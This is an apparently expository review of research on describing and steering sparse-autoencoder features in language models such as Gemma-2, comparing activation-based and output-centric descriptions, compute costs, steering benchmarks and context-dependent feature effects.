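| Composition | 23% | They cover different aspects that make sense together |
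| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens express a broader concept than the activating text |
| Different | 13% | They have no clear connection |

The paper gives feature 5635, which involves events and units of time, as an example of composition. Its example of similarity is a feature in layer 3 whose descriptions both concern genres such as horror and drama.

The example of abstraction is less convincing. MaxAct's description of a layer-21 feature was information about bird species and wildlife activities, while VocabProj's was birdwatching and ornithology, particularly observing and recording birds in their natural habitats. If anything, VocabProj's description sounds narrower. Whether a pair of descriptions counts as "similar" or "abstraction" may depend a good deal on who sorts them.

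For one feature in the "different" group, MaxAct's description was notable locations, organisations and events, while VocabProj's was self-reflection, purpose and "generalization" in literature or philosophy. TokenChange's description of the same feature mentions the term "general". The feature may only promote that word, and an explainer model may have added the philosophy when it generated a theme for a noisy list. If so, the apparent disagreement between input and output is partly an error in one of the descriptions.

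The 100 pairs are also not typical of all features, because the analysis considered only descriptions that had passed both tests. On Gemma's MLP features, only about a fifth of VocabProj descriptions pass the input test. Those that pass probably describe features whose inputs and outputs resemble each other, so among all features the two kinds of description probably agree less than 41% of the time. Still, even good descriptions of the same feature often differed in useful ways in this sample.

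### Activating dead features

On Neuronpedia's data, up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs were dead. For the dead-feature test, the team sampled 1,850 such features and tried to activate each with 1,600 short prompts based on its output-centric descriptions and tokens. Gemini wrote 150 of these prompts as sentences. The other 1,450 were random combinations of one to 32 tokens found by VocabProj and TokenChange, placed after the marker that begins every text. A feature counted as revived if any prompt activated it, so the test required no judge or subjective comparison.

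This revived 85 MLP features and 491 residual ones, or 31% of the sample. The paper gives the rates as 9.1% for MLP features and 62% for residual ones, but the second rate doesn't fit a sample of 1,850 divided equally between the two types. 491 is 53% of 925, and a rate of 62% would imply that only about 790 residual features were sampled. The raw counts are probably more reliable.

One of the revived features, in layer 23, had the VocabProj description "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A heading about "Player Agency" and branching narratives activated it. When the researchers amplified the feature, all six continuations they show were about games or players, counting one about a night of bowling. In this case, a description written from the weights alone led to an input that activated the feature and correctly predicted the feature's effect on the output.

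Most of the revivals were less informative, because for 423 of the 576 features the successful prompt was just the opening marker and one token. Gemini's sentences account for only 70, fewer than 4% of all the features tested. A lone token at the start of a text is an unusual input, and a feature that responds to it may still play no part in processing ordinary text. It is also hard to know how much the output-centric methods contributed without testing tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. If random tokens revived nearly as many features, the revivals would be due to the unusual format rather than the methods.

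A feature can also look dead because too little text was searched. For one Gemma-2 SAE, Neuronpedia lists 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. A feature that activates at random on one token in ten million would have a 62% chance of never appearing in that sample. Searching more text would reveal many such features but take more compute.

### The cost of each method

The revised paper estimates how many arithmetic operations each method needs to describe every MLP neuron in Gemma-2 2B. MaxAct needs 3.9 × 10¹⁶ on a sample of 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, VocabProj 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and TokenChange 9.9 × 10¹³. By these estimates, the two output-centric methods each need less than a hundredth of the operations MaxAct does. The MaxAct and VocabProj estimates are easy to reproduce, but the TokenChange estimate is not.

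VocabProj multiplies each neuron's vector by the unembedding matrix once. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, and its unembedding matrix has 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers. With one multiplication and one addition per number, the total is

*26 × 9,216 × 2 × 256,000 × 2,304 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴*

which matches the published figure.

MaxAct's sample contains 3.2 million tokens, so its total comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. At that rate, TokenChange's 9.9 × 10¹³ operations pay for about 8,100 tokens. TokenChange uses 1,024 tokens per run, so the estimate covers roughly eight runs. But the model has almost 240,000 neurons, and the method clamps one feature at a time. A separate run for each neuron would take

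*239,616 × 1,024 × 1.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸*

operations, or about 77 times as many as MaxAct. Reusing the computation from the layers before the clamped neuron would save around half of this, which still leaves TokenChange far more expensive.

For the larger Gemma-2 9B and 27B models, the TokenChange estimate is again equivalent to about eight runs, even though these models have many more neurons. The published estimates therefore cannot include a separate run for each neuron, and the paper's explanation of the calculation does not include a reason for the number eight.

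Whether TokenChange takes less compute than MaxAct depends on how many features are being described. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that their methods need at most two runs of the model, which is true for a single feature. MaxAct needs millions of tokens, but it records every feature's activations in the same pass. If MaxAct uses a sample of 3.2 million tokens, TokenChange takes less compute for up to about 3,100 features and more beyond that. TokenChange is therefore better suited to describing a shortlist of features than to labeling a whole model.

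The paper somewhat overstates how much less compute VocabProj needs than MaxAct. It counts six operations per parameter for each token, the usual estimate for training a model, but running a model takes about two. With this correction, MaxAct needs about 46 times as much compute as VocabProj, not 140 times.

The compute MaxAct needs also depends on how much text it searches. By the paper's calculation, the gap would grow to seven or eight orders of magnitude with a dataset as large as The Pile, and TokenChange would then need less compute even with a separate run for every neuron. In practice the samples are much smaller. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 prompts for a Llama-3.1 SAE, close to the number used in the paper's smaller estimate.

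VocabProj and TokenChange take less compute than MaxAct, but they can replace it only if their descriptions are good enough. On the input test, the two methods together come within 3.5 points of MaxAct for Gemma's residual features, but the gap is 26 points for its MLP features.

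## Whether a description can predict what steering a feature does, May 2025 to late 2026

People who want to steer a model usually choose a feature by its label. To get text about apples, they find a feature labelled "apples", amplify it and check whether the output mentions apples. From May 2025, researchers measured how well this works and looked for better ways to choose features. Some also found features whose effects change with the steering strength or the surrounding text, which is hard to describe in one sentence.

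### Features that detect words and features that write them

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each SAE feature two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that rank highest when the logit lens is applied to the feature's decoder vector, which is the same calculation as VocabProj. For the input score, they took up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and found the most active token in each:

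*input score = share of these most active tokens that are among the 20*

For the output score, they amplified the feature strongly while the model read the neutral opening "In my experience,". They then checked how likely the model was to write one of the 20 tokens next:

*P = (1 − r / |V|) · p*

*output score = P(steered) − P(normal)*

Here *p* and *r* are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, and *|V|* is the vocabulary size. The score is near 1 when amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the listed tokens, and near 0 when it makes none of them much more likely.

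Few of the 6,800 features sampled from Gemma-2 2B and 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between.

One layer-8 feature is active on the word "primary", and its 20 tokens include many spellings of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate amplification, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

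In early layers, VocabProj's tokens are often the ones the feature responds to, so a description based on them describes the input rather than the output. This fits the 2025 paper's finding that VocabProj's output scores improve with depth. About 60% of all the features had output scores below 0.01.

A feature with a low output score can still affect the output, however. The "primary" feature promotes "school", but the score doesn't reflect this because it is based only on VocabProj's tokens. TokenChange could detect this effect.

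### How much filtering helps

Arad and colleagues proposed steering only with features that have high output scores. In their own test, this roughly doubled the number of listed tokens per steered text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. The test is somewhat circular, because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, provides a more independent test. It gives the model an instruction and steers it towards a concept. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. AxBench had found SAE features much worse for steering than prompting or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. These are the scores for Gemma-2 9B:

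| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as published by AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published by AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

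The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe comes from comparing their filtered scores with AxBench's published ones. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter raised scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering accounts for about 70% of the total gain at layer 20 and 25% at layer 31. The rest appeared when they reran the benchmark without a filter, and they attribute it to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

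The comparison with LoRA also favours the filtered features, because their scores average only the concepts whose features remained after filtering, while LoRA's score covers all the concepts. Filtering helps someone who can choose among many features, but not someone who needs a particular concept whose feature has been filtered out.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got good steering mostly by using better labels. They took the labels from tags on posts in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a feature was active far more often in posts tagged "baseball" than in other posts, "baseball" became a candidate label. With labels from several of the sites, SAE features in Gemma-2 9B steered about as well as LoRA. When they amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked for "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking.

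Their method also included an output-score filter, but dropping it made only a modest difference. This conflicts less with Arad and colleagues than it seems, because the filter's threshold was 0.001, which adds only 0.08 at layer 20 and 0.03 at layer 31 in the table above. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one setting for all, so labels were not the only improvement. Still, the features they selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels and the output score was not used, so activation data can evidently help to find features that steer well.

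Their examples also include some odd judgements. With an "ornithology" feature amplified, the model began a history of Walt Disney by describing a "mousey-looking bird" that grew up among finches. The judge scored this text zero on whether it included the concept. The 2025 output-based evaluation also relies on a judge model and may contain similar mistakes.

### Interpretable features and useful ones

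In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE for interpretability and steering. The interpretability score measured how well a judge could use descriptions to predict which text activates the features. The steering score came from AxBench's procedure. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a well-described feature will steer better than a poorly described one in the same SAE.

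Wang and colleagues also proposed another way to choose features. They amplify a feature and measure the change in

*C = −log p(most likely next token)*

If the top token's probability rises from 20% to 60%, *C* falls by about 1.1. They rank features by the size of the change in *C*, in either direction, then try several groups from the ranking and keep the one that steers best. Among features chosen this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell almost to zero, with a tau of 0.08.

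The paper reports a 52.52% average improvement over selection by output score, but its main table shows gains of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. Selection by output score did better on some types of SAE, such as Gemma-2 9B's "gated" SAEs, where it reached 0.389 and the new rule 0.143. The new rule also ignores which token became more likely, so it can find a feature with a strong effect but can't help to describe that effect.

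All of these AxBench tests used labels based on activations, so selecting features by their effect helps partly by keeping those whose labels happen to match what they do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed keeping the feature and rewriting its label instead. Running AxBench on the same features with both MaxAct and Ensemble Raw labels would show how much the new labels help.

### Effects that change with strength

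A better label may not be enough if a feature does different things at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found the clearest case in a feature of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B. The text that activates this feature suggests it is about disclaimers in which the model calls itself an AI and compares itself with humans. Without steering, 97% of the answers to three introspective questions contained a disclaimer, and 6% used a collective "we" voice. When the researchers suppressed the feature, 61% contained a disclaimer and all of them used the "we" voice. The text was as varied as normal text and rarely repeated itself.

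The label predicts the drop in disclaimers but not the change in voice. An output-centric description might have predicted both, if VocabProj and TokenChange list "we" among the suppressed tokens.

A disclaimer feature in Qwen3 1.7B is harder to explain this way. Amplifying it reduced disclaimers from 88% of answers to 34%, and the model began to write about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". VocabProj can't represent this change in behavior because it ranks tokens the same way at every positive strength. TokenChange measures only one high value, so it might describe the contemplation and miss the disclaimers. The output-based evaluation pools the texts from its four strengths, so a description that fits only some of the texts could still pass.

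It is unclear how common these switches are. Only 12 of the 96 contemplative Qwen answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 normal ones. A planned screen of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point out that Qwen's text had often broken down by the strengths at which a switch would appear. Standard checks for broken text had missed this, and detected no failures in some settings where word variety was a third of normal.

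Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen features together, about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one left recipes and car instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced a "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" with codes such as "Vc. 100+" where the ingredients and quantities should be.

Suppressing three features is also a bigger push, about 1.9 times as large, so the researchers ran controls:

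| Intervention on Qwen | Texts with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions, at a similar total strength | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The other sets of three also damaged the text, often more severely, but in different ways. In Gemma, amplifying features together in a similar experiment broke 58% of the answers to ordinary requests. Amplifying one feature alone broke none, and random directions of matching size broke 1.7%.

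A reader of three labels about philosophy, disclaimers and wonder would not expect steering to ruin a soup recipe. VocabProj, TokenChange and the output-based evaluation examine features one at a time, so they cannot show that the model uses one feature in place of another that has been suppressed.

### Effects that change with context

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a feature has the same effect wherever it is active. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how every token's logit changed, which gave one vector per context. If the feature always does the same thing, the vectors point in the same direction.

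The study used three SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B and began with features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects in one consistent direction. Another 19% or so had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Most of the rest had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

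Features for copying and rule-following were even less consistent, with a single direction in 3 of 239 cases. Hoang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Such features can strongly affect accuracy. Removing nine of them together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

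TokenChange's averaging would hide much of what a copying feature does. Suppose the effect has the same size at all 1,024 positions, and the average cosine similarity between the effects at two positions is *c*. The averaged effect then has a relative length of

*√[(1 + 1,023c) / 1,024]*

If the effects are identical, *c* is 1 and no length is lost. If *c* is 0.25, half the length remains. If *c* is 0, only 3% remains, and the tokens at the top of the list would be mostly noise. VocabProj uses no context, so it can't represent copying either. "Copies the word that followed last time" would be an excellent description, but an explainer model is unlikely to infer it from a list of tokens. The output-based evaluation might not score it highly anyway, because openings such as "I think" contain almost nothing to copy.

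These figures probably overstate the problem for descriptions, because the vectors cover Gemma's whole vocabulary, while a description needs only the few tokens that change most. Two effects could share their top 20 tokens and still differ a lot across the rest of the vocabulary. The counts also depend on the cut-offs for calling an effect consistent. They come from one layer in the middle of one model, where Arad and colleagues found that output scores are generally low.

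The inputs that activate a feature can vary in a similar way. In 2025, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues argued in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* that many features need several descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 texts that strongly activate a feature, sorts them into five clusters and describes each cluster separately. They tested it on about 60 features per model by measuring how often text written from a description activates the feature more than random text does. Chance is 0.5. On Llama neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.71, compared with 0.55 for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' Ensemble Raw. The average over all five was 0.52, so much of PRISM's lead comes from picking the best description afterwards.

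Kopf and colleagues' results also provide an independent check on Ensemble Raw's input score. On Gemma's residual features, Ensemble Raw scored 0.58, MaxAct 0.60 and Neuronpedia's labels 0.62. The margins of error are about 0.09, so these scores neither support nor rule out the 10-point advantage in the 2025 paper.

### Predicting effects from activations

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gave a mathematical reason why activation data can mislead. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are more active when it occurs. But ordinary text produces only certain combinations of activations, and steering can push the model outside them. Two models could respond identically to every combination in the data but differently to steering, and no score based on that data could distinguish them.

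MaxAct descriptions also depend only on activations, so by the same argument they can't guarantee a correct prediction of what steering a feature does. They can still contain a good guess, because an explainer model has learned a lot about language and may correctly infer that a feature active on "trade" will promote "war". This may be why MaxAct descriptions did so well on the output test for Llama's residual features.

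Guo and colleagues' alternative uses the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in the activations:

*predicted effect = average of (change made by the intervention · gradient of the output)*

They tested it on four models and tasks such as naming a country's language. When they switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted in 91–97% of cases whether the answer would become more or less likely. A linear fit to activation data was right in 17–35%. It scored below 50% partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong, for features that were active only earlier in the prompt.

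Unlike VocabProj, this gradient method accounts for what later layers do. One backward pass gives predictions for every feature at that layer, but only for one output, whereas TokenChange covers every output token for one feature. The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most features. Finding the effect of such strong steering still requires running the model at that strength, as TokenChange does.

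### Output tokens in description tools

Neuronpedia lets people see the tokens a feature promotes and try steering with it, but an automated pipeline may not use this information. Delphi, EleutherAI's widely used library for describing features, doesn't examine promoted tokens, according to Parkhamchuk and Payne, who began a project on its failures in autumn 2025. They checked its descriptions of 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven of the 19 described an input pattern when the feature was better explained by its effect on the next token. Those seven are 14% of the full sample, with an uncertainty range of about 7% to 26%.

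They then built an agent that could look up promoted tokens, steer the model and test its own hypotheses, which cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The agent rarely used steering. It was scored on how well its descriptions predicted which text activates a feature, and knowing the feature's effect didn't raise its scores. On 27 features, it averaged 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi.

Human experts with the same kinds of tools averaged only 68%, although their descriptions were meant to cover edge cases and effects on output. One expert description, that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications, scored 55% at identifying activating text, while Delphi's description of the same feature's input pattern scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that automated methods get such features wrong, but they tested only Delphi and their own agent, not Ensemble Raw.
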